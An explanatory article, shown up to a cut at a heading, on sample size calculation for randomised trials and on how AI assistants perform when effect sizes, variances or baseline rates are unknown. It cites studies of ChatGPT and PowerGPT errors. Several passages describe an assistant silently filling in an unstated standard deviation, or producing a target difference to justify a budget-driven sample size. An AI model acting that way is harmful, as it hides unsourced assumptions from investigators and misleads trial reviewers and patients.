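# AI advice on clinical study design when effect sizes, variances or baseline rates are unknown

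## What a sample size calculation needs

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the groups' outcomes. Before recruitment starts, the investigators calculate how many patients they need. This sample size calculation goes into the protocol and the grant application, and it largely determines the trial's cost and length. Investigators have traditionally worked with a statistician or used a textbook formula or a dedicated program. Some now ask a conversational AI tool, often without knowing one or more of the quantities the calculation requires.

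### Why the size comes first

The reasons for fixing the sample size in advance are partly ethical. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) point out in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* that a trial that is too small can burden its patients without answering the research question, while one that is too large exposes more people than necessary to the uncertainty of an experiment. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) add in *Statistical primer* that money can be wasted and, more subtly, that oversized trials can find statistically significant differences that have no clinical importance.

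Fixing the sample size in advance also guards against false positives. Investigators who keep checking the data and stop as soon as the result looks significant raise their risk of a false positive. By the standard tables, five unadjusted looks at the data, each using the usual 5% threshold, bring the overall risk to about 14%. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting randomised trials, puts it closer to 19%, which is the usual figure for ten looks. Trials can stop early or grow part-way through, but only under rules the investigators wrote down beforehand.

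### The inputs, and who can supply them

The running example is a hypothetical trial that compares a new blood-pressure drug with placebo in two arms of equal size. Its outcome is systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

Researchers usually set the significance level and the power by convention. The significance level is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, and most trials use 5%, two-sided, meaning that a difference in either direction counts. Power is the probability that the trial gives a statistically significant result if a stated true difference exists, and most trials aim for 80% or 90%. These conventions accept a 10% or 20% risk of missing a real effect but only a 5% risk of a false positive. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, reads this as a deliberate preference for avoiding false positives. The mathematics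 does not require this imbalance, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts other values in some cases in its version of the international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9. It also advises keeping the risk of a missed effect as low as feasible, especially where a trial would be hard to repeat. An assistant that fills in 5% and 90% unasked does little harm if it shows them, because any reviewer will recognise them as defaults.

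The target difference is the difference between treatment groups that a trial is sized to detect, and choosing it is mainly a value judgement. Investigators often set it at the minimal important difference, the smallest difference that patients or clinicians would consider worth having. Hickey and colleagues say plainly that the statistician cannot decide this. Cook and colleagues want the difference to matter to at least one key group, such as patients, health professionals, regulators or funders. They also warn that nobody can assume its importance is self-evident unless the outcome is death or another serious adverse event.

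The target difference also depends on what the drug can do, since it may be incapable of producing the effect that patients would value. The FDA guideline allows investigators to base the target on the smallest clinically relevant effect, or on the effect they anticipate if that is larger. An investigator who says "I don't know the effect size" may therefore mean that they don't know what would matter to patients, which is a question for patients and clinicians, or that they don't know what the drug does. The second is hardly a failing, since the trial exists to find that out.

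Investigators have to estimate the remaining inputs, which are facts about the patients and the setting. Statisticians call the main ones nuisance parameters, meaning quantities that the calculation needs but that the trial is not meant to investigate. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the nuisance parameter is the standard deviation, which describes how widely patients' values vary around their group's average. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a heart attack, it is the baseline rate, the proportion of patients in the control group expected to have the event. Unlike a target difference, a standard deviation has a true value in a given population, so an estimate of it can be wrong. Hickey and colleagues caution that figures from an earlier study may not apply to a new trial that has different eligibility criteria or defines the outcome differently.

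| Input | Kind | Where a value comes from | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance level | Convention | Common practice, regulators | 5%, two-sided |
| Power | Convention | Common practice, funders | 90% |
| Target difference | Value judgement, limited by what is plausible | Patients, clinicians, earlier evidence | 5 mmHg |
| Standard deviation | Fact to estimate | Earlier trials, patient records, pilot data | 12 mmHg |
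| Baseline rate | Fact to estimate | The same sources | Not needed |
| Dropout | Fact to estimate | Trials in similar patients | None in the base case |
| Correlation within clusters | Fact to estimate | Earlier clustered trials | Not needed |

### From the inputs to a number

For a comparison of two averages, the standard formula is

n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

where n is the number of patients in each arm, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which the formula assumes to be the same in both arms, and δ (delta) is the target difference. The letter α stands for the significance level and β for the probability of missing a real effect, so power is 1 − β. The two z terms translate those probabilities into distances along the normal, bell-shaped curve: z_α/2 is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% level, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.282 for 90%.

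The difference observed in a trial varies by chance around the true difference, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is σ√(2/n). To be statistically significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For 90% of trials to reach significance, the true difference must be another 1.282 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting δ equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for n gives the formula.

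In the running example, (1.960 + 1.282)² is about 10.51, and 2 × 10.51 × 144 / 25 is just over 121, which rounds up to 122 patients per arm. At that size the standard error is about 1.5 mmHg, so any observed difference above roughly 3 mmHg would be statistically significant, even though the investigators sized the trial for a difference of 5 mmHg. With 80% power instead of 90%, the trial would need 91 patients per arm.

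Hickey and colleagues work through a fictitious trial of watermelon extract for blood pressure, with a target difference of 7 mmHg, a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and 80% power. The formula gives 33 patients per arm, and more exact software gives 34. That discrepancy is small compared with the almost fourfold difference in size between two blood-pressure trials with unremarkable-looking inputs. Most of the fourfold difference comes from the target difference and the standard deviation, which both enter the formula as squares. Halving the target difference, for instance, quadruples the required sample size.

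For a comparison of two proportions, a common formula is

n = [z_α/2 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the baseline rate, p₂ is the rate expected with the new treatment, and p̄ is the average of the two. No separate standard deviation appears, because the scatter of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its rate. The Arterial Revascularization Trial, a comparison of two ways of grafting arteries in heart bypass surgery, supplies real figures. According to Hickey and colleagues, its investigators expected 25% of patients to die within ten years in one arm and 20% in the other, and wanted 90% power. The formula gives 1,464 patients per arm, which is the number that the investigators reached by a survival method.

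A sample size calculation needs the baseline rate as well as the difference to be detected. Detecting a five-point reduction from a baseline rate of 10%, instead of 25%, would take only 582 patients per arm. A five-point reduction equals one fifth fewer deaths only when the baseline is 25%. At 10%, one fifth fewer deaths means a fall to 8%, and detecting that takes about 4,300 patients per arm. An investigator who gives a relative reduction without a baseline rate therefore leaves the sample size almost entirely undetermined.

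The power of a survival trial, which measures the time until an event such as death or relapse, depends directly on the number of events rather than the number of patients. The calculation therefore gives the number of events needed, and investigators use assumptions about recruitment and follow-up to work out how many patients to enrol. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reproduces an example from a cancer trial whose investigators needed 106 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.58 (events occurring at 58% of the control group's rate) with 80% power, and planned to randomise 132 patients to get them.

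All these formulas give the number of patients needed in the analysis, so investigators have to recruit more to allow for dropout. If they expect a fraction x to drop out, they divide by 1 − x. With 20% dropout, the 122 per arm in the running example becomes 153. (Adding 20% instead gives 147, which is too few.) This correction is adequate only if patients drop out at random. If those who are doing badly leave first, a bigger trial doesn't remove the resulting bias. Patients who stop the treatment but stay in the analysis dilute the difference between the arms. In the bypass trial, 16.4% of the patients assigned to the double graft did not receive it.

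Some trials randomise whole clinics, schools or villages. Patients in the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient from another clinic. The intracluster correlation, usually written ρ (rho), measures that resemblance from 0 (none) to 1 (identical outcomes within a cluster). The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster. If the blood-pressure trial randomised clinics with 20 patients each, even a ρ of 0.05 would multiply the sample size by 1.95, and each arm would need 238 patients.

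### Why "medium" is not an input

The two-means formula depends on δ and σ only through their ratio, δ/σ, which is called the standardised effect size or Cohen's d. It is named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who labelled values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. In the running example, d is 5/12, or about 0.42. Hislop, Adewuyi and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, note that d is easy to calculate and puts different outcomes, conditions and studies on a common scale.

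A "medium" effect means half a standard deviation, whatever the disease, drug or outcome. If blood pressure in the trial population has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, a medium effect is 6 mmHg; in a more varied population with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, it is 10 mmHg. On a pain scale, it is some number of points that nobody has compared with what patients notice. With 90% power, the calculation gives 85 patients per arm for all of these trials. GraphPad, a maker of statistical software, points out that with 80% power, small, medium and large effects always lead to about 400, 65 and 26 patients per group. At a given power, choosing a standard effect size amounts to choosing a standard sample size, so the calculation adds nothing.

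A "medium" effect can be very ambitious for a yes-or-no outcome. Cook and colleagues give 2.48 as the roughly corresponding odds ratio. A treatment that reduced the odds of an event by that factor would lower the event rate from a baseline of 20% to about 9%, which few new drugs could be expected to do.

Statisticians have long objected to this shortcut. *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination* (Lenth, 2001) criticises "ill-advised shortcuts" and lists Cohen's measures among its topics. Elsewhere, Lenth wrote that requests for the sample size to detect a "medium" difference are all too easy to answer, and called the practice behind them "not consistent with good science". Cook and colleagues treat a target based solely on a standardised effect size as a last resort. The objection matters for AI advice because an AI, like a person, can use the label to produce a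 sample size while knowing nothing about the trial.

### What an assistant adds

Here, an assistant is a conversational AI tool built on a large language model, with or without attached software such as a calculator or search. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a reply piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. When asked for a sample size, a model without attached software can write out the formula, substitute the values and work through the arithmetic, all as text.

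A model with tools can hand the arithmetic to other software. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) built and tested one such system, PowerGPT, in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*. The model picks out the difference, standard deviation and power from the user's plain-language description of the study and puts them in a structured request. The R function power.t.test then does the calculation, and the model explains the result. This should prevent arithmetic errors, but the sample size will still be wrong if 12 mmHg was not the right standard deviation.

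Statistical software is fairly rigid about missing values. Gan describes an R function, pwr.t.test, that relates four quantities (sample size, standardised effect size, significance level and power) and solves for any one of them given the other three. If both the sample size and the effect size are blank, it stops with an error. However, a similar function, power.t.test, uses a standard deviation of 1 if the user does not supply one, which would be far too small for blood pressure in mmHg. A language model that calls such a function can fill in a missing value before the function runs, so no error appears. Lu and colleagues write that when users cannot specify an effect size, PowerGPT "suggests reasonable assumptions" or asks for other information.

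A suggested value may be sensible, but it may also have no source, and the resulting 122 looks the same as a 122 based on three earlier trials and a survey of patients. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that investigators should report the "rationale or provenance of all quantities" behind the outcome values they anticipate, which they cannot do for a number if they never learned where it came from. An investigator planning the blood-pressure trial may well have settled on the difference of 5 mmHg but not know the standard deviation of 12, or may know neither. What should happen when the investigator says "I don't know" to one of these inputs?

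## What a wrong assumption does to a trial

Suppose an assistant fills in a standard deviation of 12 mmHg for a blood-pressure trial, and the investigators accept it, set a target difference of 5 mmHg, and recruit 122 patients per arm. The trial's power then depends on how much patients' blood pressure actually varies and on the drug's true effect.

### Power lost in the blood-pressure trial

A trial's real power is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below the true difference divided by the true standard error, minus 1.960. If the standard deviation is 15 mmHg instead of 12, the standard error is 15 × √(2/122), or 1.92 mmHg. Dividing 5 by 1.92 gives 2.60, and subtracting 1.960 leaves 0.64, which corresponds to a power of 74%. The investigators think they have a one in ten chance of missing a 5 mmHg effect, but the chance is about one in four.

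| True standard deviation (mmHg) | True difference (mmHg) | Power with 122 per arm | Smallest significant result (mmHg) | Average significant result (mmHg) | Patients per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 90% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 122 |
| 15 | 5 | 74% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 190 |
| 12 | 3 | 50% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 337 |
| 15 | 3 | 35% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 526 |

Few reviewers would query an assumed standard deviation of 12 when the true value is 15, but the investigators would need over 50% more patients than planned. If only the effect size is wrong, and the drug lowers pressure by 3 mmHg instead of 5, the trial has an even chance of detecting the effect. If both assumptions are wrong, power is about 35%, and the investigators would have needed more than four times as many patients.

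A trial with 35% power will probably end without a significant result, and it will leave the size of the effect unclear. If it observes a difference of 3 mmHg, its 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.8 to 6.8 mmHg. That range includes both zero and the 5 mmHg the investigators were hoping for.

A significant result would also be misleading, because it would overstate the drug's effect. With a standard deviation of 15, the observed difference has to reach about 3.8 mmHg to be significant. If the true difference is 3, every significant result in the drug's favour overstates it by at least a quarter. The average significant result is 5.0 mmHg, which overstates it by about two thirds. The investigators planned for a difference of 5.0, so a successful trial would seem to confirm their assumption, and the reported standard deviation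 would be the only sign of a problem.

Assuming too large an effect can be easier to justify than assuming too small a standard deviation. If patients and clinicians chose 5 mmHg as the smallest difference worth having, a trial that often misses a 3 mmHg effect is working roughly as designed. If 5 mmHg was a guess at the drug's effect and 3 mmHg would still have been worth knowing about, missing it is a real loss. Assuming too small a standard deviation can't be justified in the same way, because it lowers the chance of detecting even the agreed difference.

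### A wrong baseline rate

Suppose investigators hope a treatment will cut the rate of some event from 18% to 14%, and they want 80% power. The formula for two proportions gives 1,318 patients per arm. Then the control group's rate turns out to be 12%. If the treatment still prevents the same share of events, two in nine, the treated group's rate is 9.3%, and the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.7. Power falls to about 60%. Restoring 80% power would take about 2,100 patients per arm.

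If the treatment instead lowers the rate by four percentage points whatever the baseline, comparing 12% with 8% rather than 18% with 14% would raise power to about 93%, because observed rates vary less when the true rate is closer to zero. An assistant that guesses the baseline rate therefore needs to know whether the investigator expects a relative or an absolute effect. If it guesses that too, it cannot tell whether an error in the baseline would lower or raise the trial's power.

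### Too many patients, or no trial at all

Wrong inputs can also make a trial too large. If the true standard deviation in the blood-pressure trial were 9 mmHg, 69 patients per arm would have been enough. The investigators would have recruited 106 more people than they needed. Half of those people would have taken a placebo, and the other half would have been exposed to harm if the drug turned out to be harmful.

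A cautious guess can stop a trial from starting. An assistant that assumes a standard deviation of 18 mmHg to be safe will ask for 273 patients per arm. A group of clinics that could recruit only 130 per arm would probably give up, although 122 would have been enough if the true value was 12. This error leaves no published record, so nobody can count how often it happens. Choosing a cautious value for every unknown input is therefore a poor general way to correct for optimism.

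### How far off human planners have been

Researchers have often compared the values investigators assumed with those later observed in their trials. Standard deviations and baseline rates allow the cleanest comparison, because the trial itself measures them.

*Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials* (Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 215 two-arm trials from six leading medical journals and could compare the assumptions about the control group with the results in 145 of them. The assumption was off by more than 30% in 31% of those trials and by more than 50% in 17%. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, and assumptions were no more accurate in larger trials than in smaller ones.

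An earlier review, *Underpowering in randomized trials reporting a sample size calculation* (Vickers, 2003), compared only planned and observed standard deviations, in trials from four major journals. The observed value exceeded the planned one for 80% of outcomes, and about a quarter of the trials needed five times as many patients as planned. Because sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, patients in those trials varied more than twice as much as the investigators had assumed. Charles and colleagues did not find this pattern in their fairly small group of trials with continuous outcomes, where the planned standard deviation was, if anything, slightly too high. It is hard to say which result is more typical today.

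The larger and more recent evidence suggests that investigators tend to assume baseline rates that are too high. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) examined trials published in three top journals from 2010 to 2019. Among the 321 trials with usable event rates, investigators had assumed too high a rate in the control group in 61% and too low a rate in 37%. The median assumed rate was 11% and the median observed rate was 9%. One likely reason is that care had improved since the earlier studies on which investigators relied. The typical trial enrolled almost exactly the number of participants planned, so recruitment was not the problem.

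In malaria trials that randomise whole communities, investigators mostly guess how much outcomes will differ between clusters. Biggs, Challenger and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of sample size estimation accuracy on power*, found 65 sample size calculations that allowed for clustering. In 44 of them, the investigators had no prior data to support the value they used. Only 13 trials reported the true figure afterwards, and it often implied less power than planned. Later teams could make better assumptions if more trials reported this figure.

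The record on treatment effects looks much worse. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) covers 38 trials in critically ill adults with death as the main outcome. On average, investigators had planned for a reduction in mortality of 10.1 percentage points and observed 1.4. Only two trials achieved the planned reduction or more. In 26 trials, the confidence interval ruled out an effect as large as the one planned for, but in 31 it did not rule out a 3-point reduction, which at least one team of investigators had considered worth looking for.

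Olivier and colleagues found overestimated effects in 82% of 263 cardiovascular trials, and Biggs and colleagues found that 73% of observed effects in malaria trials were smaller than predicted. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025) compared 50 protocols approved by a Dutch ethics committee with the eventual results. Measured in standard deviations, the median target effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. The target was larger than the observed effect in 80% of the trials.

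These figures overstate how badly investigators guess. Olivier and colleagues point out that an ethical trial requires real doubt about whether the treatment works, so a fair share of treatments will turn out to do little. A trial designed to show benefit must still target an effect above zero, and that target may be the smallest clinically important difference rather than a forecast. However, only 18 of the 263 cardiovascular trials justified their effect size this way, and 57% gave no justification.

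In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took one result from each of 23,747 trials in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews in health care. They divided each estimated effect by its standard error, then removed the part of the spread in these ratios that chance alone would produce. This gave them the distribution of true effects relative to standard errors, which they used to calculate achieved power, meaning each trial's chance of a significant result given the treatment's real effect. The median was 13%, and about 88% of trials had less than 80% power. They stress that this does not make the original calculations wrong, because many treatments do less than people hoped.

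When a trial has low achieved power, whatever the cause, a significant result tends to overstate the true effect. According to van Zwet and colleagues, a result that only just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. If a trial with the median power of 13% reaches significance, the expected overstatement is a factor of 2.9.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, extended this approach to 326,060 results from medical abstracts and corrected for selective publication. One of their examples is a trial of a treatment to clear resistant bacteria from the skin and nose of carriers, which reported a hazard ratio of 0.70 with a p-value of 0.03. Their adjusted estimate is about 0.80, and they put the chance that an exact repeat would again be significant in the same direction at about one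 in three. An investigator or assistant who designed a new trial to detect the reported 0.70 would probably be planning for too large an effect.

Investigators also seem not to recognize when their own trials are likely to fail. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators who had recently registered a trial how likely it was to succeed. For the 104 trials with results, the average forecast chance of a significant main outcome was 60%, but only 43% of the trials achieved one. On the usual measure of forecast accuracy, the investigators did no better than someone who answered "50%" every time, although they had some ability to tell more promising trials from less promising ones. Only one in six of those invited replied, so the sample may not be representative.

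### Working backwards from the budget

Some of these wrong assumptions are deliberate. Many investigators start with the number of patients they can afford. Aberegg and colleagues describe how these investigators estimate how many people they can enrol, keep the conventional significance level and power, and solve for the treatment effect. They then present that effect as the one they expected. Charles and colleagues cite a name for this practice, the "sample size samba", and concede that nobody can detect it from published reports.

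Suppose the blood-pressure investigators can enroll at most 60 patients per arm. Working backward from that number, the sample-size formula gives a detectable difference of 7.1 mmHg with 90% power. If they write 7.1 mmHg into the protocol as the target difference, anyone who checks the calculation will get 60 patients per arm. But if the difference that matters is still 5 mmHg, the trial has about 63% power to detect it.

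The treatment effect is the natural assumption to adjust when a trial needs a smaller sample, because sample size is so sensitive to it and because reviewers would notice an unusual significance level or power. In an example from Aberegg and colleagues, a trial with 50% mortality in the control group needs 1,076 patients in total to detect a 10-point reduction with 90% power. Lowering the power to 80% cuts the total to 816. Keeping 90% power but raising the hoped-for reduction to 15 points cuts it to 480.

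Other clinicians can sometimes see that such a target is implausible. Ridgeon, Bellomo and colleagues (2017), in *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, asked 166 readers of a critical care newsletter about ten large trials that were still running. The median estimate of the chance that a treatment would achieve its assumed effect was 15%. One trial, of the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor in severe pneumonia, planned to enrol 568 patients to detect an 11-point fall in mortality. The typical respondent thought the drug could plausibly lower mortality by 3 points at most, and detecting that would have taken 7,522 patients. For most of the trials, however, individual estimates of the chance of achieving the assumed effect ranged from 0% to 100%, so one clinician's opinion is a weak check.

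Investigators can legitimately calculate the detectable difference from a fixed number of patients if they say that they did so. Readers can then judge whether a trial that can reliably detect only differences of 7.1 mmHg or more is worth running. It is deceptive to present the calculated difference as a prior expectation. An AI assistant can make this easier without anyone intending it, because an investigator who asks it to justify 60 patients per arm is asking for a target difference that fits that number.

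### Entering "medium" when there are no data

Investigators with no data often assume a "medium" standardised effect. Two papers that evaluate AI models are examples, though neither is a trial in patients. İzgi, İzgi and Mordağ Çiçek (2026), in *A comparative analysis of large language models*, had physicians rate three chatbots' answers about oral cancer. They found no directly comparable studies, so they assumed a medium effect of f = 0.25 (f is the counterpart of Cohen's d for comparisons of several groups). With 80% power, this gave a minimum of 30 evaluations. Abozaed, Alshenaiber and colleagues (2026), in *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models*, compared teaching cases written by three models. They used the same effect size and power but calculated a sample size of 159.

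The fivefold gap between 30 and 159 arises because the first team had the same physicians rate every chatbot, while the second treated its cases as independent. The topics, oral cancer and dental teaching, played no part. Neither team said how large a difference in quality would matter to a patient or a student. But both were open about what they had done, and Abozaed and colleagues added that their calculation was only a planning reference.

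The 2026 review *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* covers 90 sample size calculations based on the trial's main outcome. Six used a standardised effect, and 34 had no justification for the assumed effect. Jansen and colleagues found especially large overestimates among trials that relied on standardised effects or expert opinion, though only a few of their 50 trials did either.

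### Is it wrong to run a trial that is too small?

The usual ethical objection to an underpowered trial is that it burdens its patients without answering its question. Aberegg and colleagues add that its "negative" result may lead doctors to abandon a treatment that works. They are particularly worried about trials with inflated targets, because the protocol states a power of 90% and readers take this to mean that the trial would have found a real effect.

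Some statisticians reject the objection, at least in its general form. In *Current Sample Size Conventions*, Bacchetti describes earlier challenges to it on the grounds that some information is better than none and that even an inconclusive study may contribute to a later systematic review. He goes further, arguing that sample size conventions themselves do serious harm. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current official guide to writing trial protocols, accepts that investigators may knowingly run an underpowered trial if they intend it for a prospectively planned meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of several trials' results.

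The arithmetic supports this reply. If the standard deviation is 15 mmHg and the true difference is 3 mmHg, a blood-pressure trial with 122 patients per arm has 35% power. Pooling four such trials raises the power to about 88%.

The pooling works only if all four trials report their results. If journals publish only the significant results, the pooled estimate will be near 5 mmHg instead of 3, and it will look precise. Chen and colleagues estimate that significant results are at least six times as likely as non-significant ones to appear in medical abstracts, although some of the missing results will be in the body of the paper, where a careful reviewer can find them. The case for small trials is therefore strong when investigators agree in advance to measure the same outcome and report whatever they find, but weak when they only hope that somebody will pool the results later.

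Investigators who know that their small trial has only 35% power can look for partners, tell patients what the trial can and cannot show, or decide not to start. They would not know to do any of this if they believed the power was 90% because an AI assistant had assumed a standard deviation without telling them. Unless they had planned to recheck the sample size partway through, they might learn of the problem only when the trial was over.

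### What to expect of an assistant when people guess too

It is fairer to judge an assistant's guesses at an unknown standard deviation against investigators' guesses than to expect them always to be right. The trials reviewed by Charles and colleagues provide a rough benchmark, since their assumption about the control group was within 30% of the observed value about 69% of the time. However, those trials were published in leading journals, and their investigators may have had better data and more statistical help than someone who asks a chatbot.

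An AI assistant should disclose its assumptions more fully than people do. Only 53% of the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed reported every input to the calculation, and 46% of the protocols in the Dutch study gave no basis for the target difference. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* already asks investigators to state where each value came from. An assistant can label its own assumptions with almost no effort, so there is little excuse for leaving one unstated, even when the value is reasonable.

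Stating a source doesn't make a number right. Olivier and colleagues found that trials that justified their event rate were no more accurate than the others, and trials that justified their effect size were less accurate, though they doubt that the justification caused the inaccuracy. An assistant that cites an earlier trial for its 12 mmHg should also show how the power changes if the true value is 15.

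Ethics review is unlikely to make up for an assistant's failure to do this. The Dutch committee commented on the sample size in nine of the 50 protocols, mostly to point out calculation errors or other technical matters, and asked for a justification of the assumptions in only three. Only one trial had a meaningfully more realistic target after review, because someone had corrected a calculation error. Reviewers tend to miss poor assumptions, so these would remain even if an assistant made no calculation errors.

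## How accurately AI tools calculate when the inputs are supplied

Even when the investigator supplies every input, an assistant can also choose the wrong formula, leave out a term or make an arithmetic error. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving a model a complete problem and comparing its answer with that of established statistical software. The early-2025 versions of ChatGPT usually came within a few percent on textbook problems, but on a routine survival trial, most first answers were about a quarter of the correct figure.

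### Textbook problems

*ChatGPT for sample-size calculation in sports medicine and exercise sciences* (Methnani, Latiri and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce the sample sizes in four published papers when given all the necessary data. The model got one right. For a survey, it used the wrong formula and reached the correct number only after further exchanges. When the researchers reused one of their prompts, it gave a completely different answer. Because GPT-3.5 is an old model, these results are now mainly of historical interest.

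Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, ran a larger test on two later models, ChatGPT-4.0 in January 2025 and ChatGPT-4o in April. They took 24 worked examples on means, proportions, correlations and simple regression from a textbook and a teaching website. They reworded each example to reduce the chance that the model had seen it in training, then submitted it twice in fresh chats. A statistician checked all the reference answers.

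ChatGPT-4.0's answers were off by an average of 4.1% in the first round and 5.1% in the second, and ChatGPT-4o's by 3.1% and 2.8%. The worst answer was 24 participants when the correct number was 19. The same model had answered 17 to the same problem two days earlier. Three of the 24 problems needed only a rule of thumb, such as ten participants per variable, which slightly lowered the average errors.

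Both models tended to give sample sizes that were too small, often by one patient per group (23 instead of 24, 41 instead of 42, 51 instead of 52). The simple formula based on the normal curve produces shortfalls of this size, as it did in the watermelon trial. A few errors were larger. The correct number for a comparison of vaccine uptake in the same people before and after a campaign was 47, but ChatGPT-4.0 gave 40 and ChatGPT-4o gave 44.

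Errors of this size have a limited effect on power. In the blood-pressure trial, recruiting 5% too few patients would lower power by less than two percentage points, and recruiting 15% too few would lower it by about five. Assuming a standard deviation of 12 mmHg when the true value is 15 would lower it by about 16. In a simple two-arm trial, a bad input is therefore a greater risk than ChatGPT-4o's arithmetic.

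The same two researchers tested newer models in *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-5, Claude, and DeepSeek for statistical analysis in medicine* (2026), though not on sample size calculations. All three models chose the right statistical test for all 32 examples on both attempts. Between 87.5% and 96.9% of their commands for Stata, a statistics program, were correct or had only low-risk flaws. The examples came from a public tutorial, so they may have been in the models' training data. Still, choosing the test is the first step in a sample size calculation, and current models seem to do it reliably for standard problems.

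### A survival trial that came out four times too small

Sample size calculations for survival trials take more steps, and ChatGPT did much worse on one such calculation. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to plan a trial of a new drug for advanced pancreatic cancer. The prompt gave median survival of 12 months on standard treatment and 18 months on the new drug, 80% power, a two-sided 5% significance level, equal arms, two years of follow-up and 15% dropout. With these inputs, Stata gives a sample size of 334 patients.

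The calculation starts with the number of deaths the trial must observe. A standard formula, published by Schoenfeld, is

D = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / (q₁ q₂ (ln HR)²)

where D is the number of deaths, q₁ and q₂ are the shares of patients in the two arms, and HR is the hazard ratio. Here the hazard ratio is 12/18, or 0.667, if the risk of death stays constant over time. With half the patients in each arm, q₁q₂ is a quarter, and the trial needs 191 deaths. About 68% of patients would die within two years. Dividing 191 by 0.68 and then by 0.85, to allow for dropout, gives a little over 330 patients, and Stata's rounding accounts for the rest.

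Dobler and colleagues ran the same prompt in ten separate chats, using a mode in which the model writes and runs its own Python code. In nine of them, ChatGPT left q₁q₂ out of the formula. That cut the required deaths from 191 to 48 and the sample size to between 78 and 88 patients. In the remaining chat, ChatGPT included the term but mistook the total number of deaths for the number needed in each arm, and it asked for 665 patients. (Dobler and colleagues write in their summary that every chat made the first mistake, but their detailed account shows this exception.)

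The median first answer was 84 patients, which would have given the trial about 29% power to detect the hoped-for benefit. Running code did not help because the code used the wrong formula, although its arithmetic was correct.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to check the number of deaths and whether it had accounted for the group proportions. All ten chats corrected the mistake, giving new answers between 311 and 350. This is encouraging for a statistician who can spot the missing term, but an investigator who can't would have had no reason to ask, and may have been pleased with a sample size as small as 84 patients.

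Dobler and colleagues recommend running several chats and treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. In this case the check would probably have been falsely reassuring, because nine of the ten first answers agreed closely but were wrong. Repeating the calculation in different software would have revealed the error immediately.

Two newer models had three attempts each. OpenAI's o3 answered 84, 84 and 333, and o4-mini answered 334, 334 and 81. Three of the six first answers were correct, a clear improvement on none out of ten, but six attempts are too few to show how reliable either model was.

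### Writing code or calling a fixed function

*MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of medical coding tasks, also lets models write and run their own code. It includes a test set of 240 sample size and power problems. GPT-4o solved 21%, GPT-4.1 solved 34% and o4-mini solved 36%. Experienced doctoral students in engineering solved six of the seven they attempted, taking an average of nearly 14 minutes per problem.

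These scores look far worse than Sebo and Wang's, but Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. By that standard, ChatGPT-4o would have scored only about 40% on the textbook problems, although more than half of its other answers were within 5%. Exact-match scoring treats an answer of 33 instead of 34 the same as an answer of 84 instead of 334. Xu and colleagues' problems were also variations on about a dozen originals, so one repeated mistake could have affected many of them. Still, the scores suggest that access to a programming language is not enough to make a model calculate reliably.

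PowerGPT, built by Lu and colleagues, gives the model less freedom. The model picks a statistical test and asks the user for the details that test requires. It then copies the values into named fields, such as "delta" for the difference between groups and "sd" for the standard deviation, and sends them to a separate calculator for that type of test, where an existing R function does the calculation.

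For survival trials, the R function uses Freedman's published method. The model never writes the formula, so it cannot leave out a term as GPT-4o did. It can still choose the wrong test or put a value in the wrong field. If a user quotes a standard error from an earlier paper and the model enters it as the standard deviation, the R function will return a sample size that is far too small.

Lu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an AI tool for the sample size needed to compare two averages, with a difference of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 80% power. The tool answers 102. But a difference three times the standard deviation is so large that the trial would need only 4 patients per group. A sample size of 102 per group would be about right if the standard deviation were 3.8.

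This example in their methods section illustrates the format and is not a test result. The 102 may be a placeholder, and it isn't evidence that PowerGPT ever returned that number. But it does show how easily a wrong sample size can look right. Many real trials have about 100 patients per group, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing 1.5 with 0.5.

### The randomised evaluation of PowerGPT

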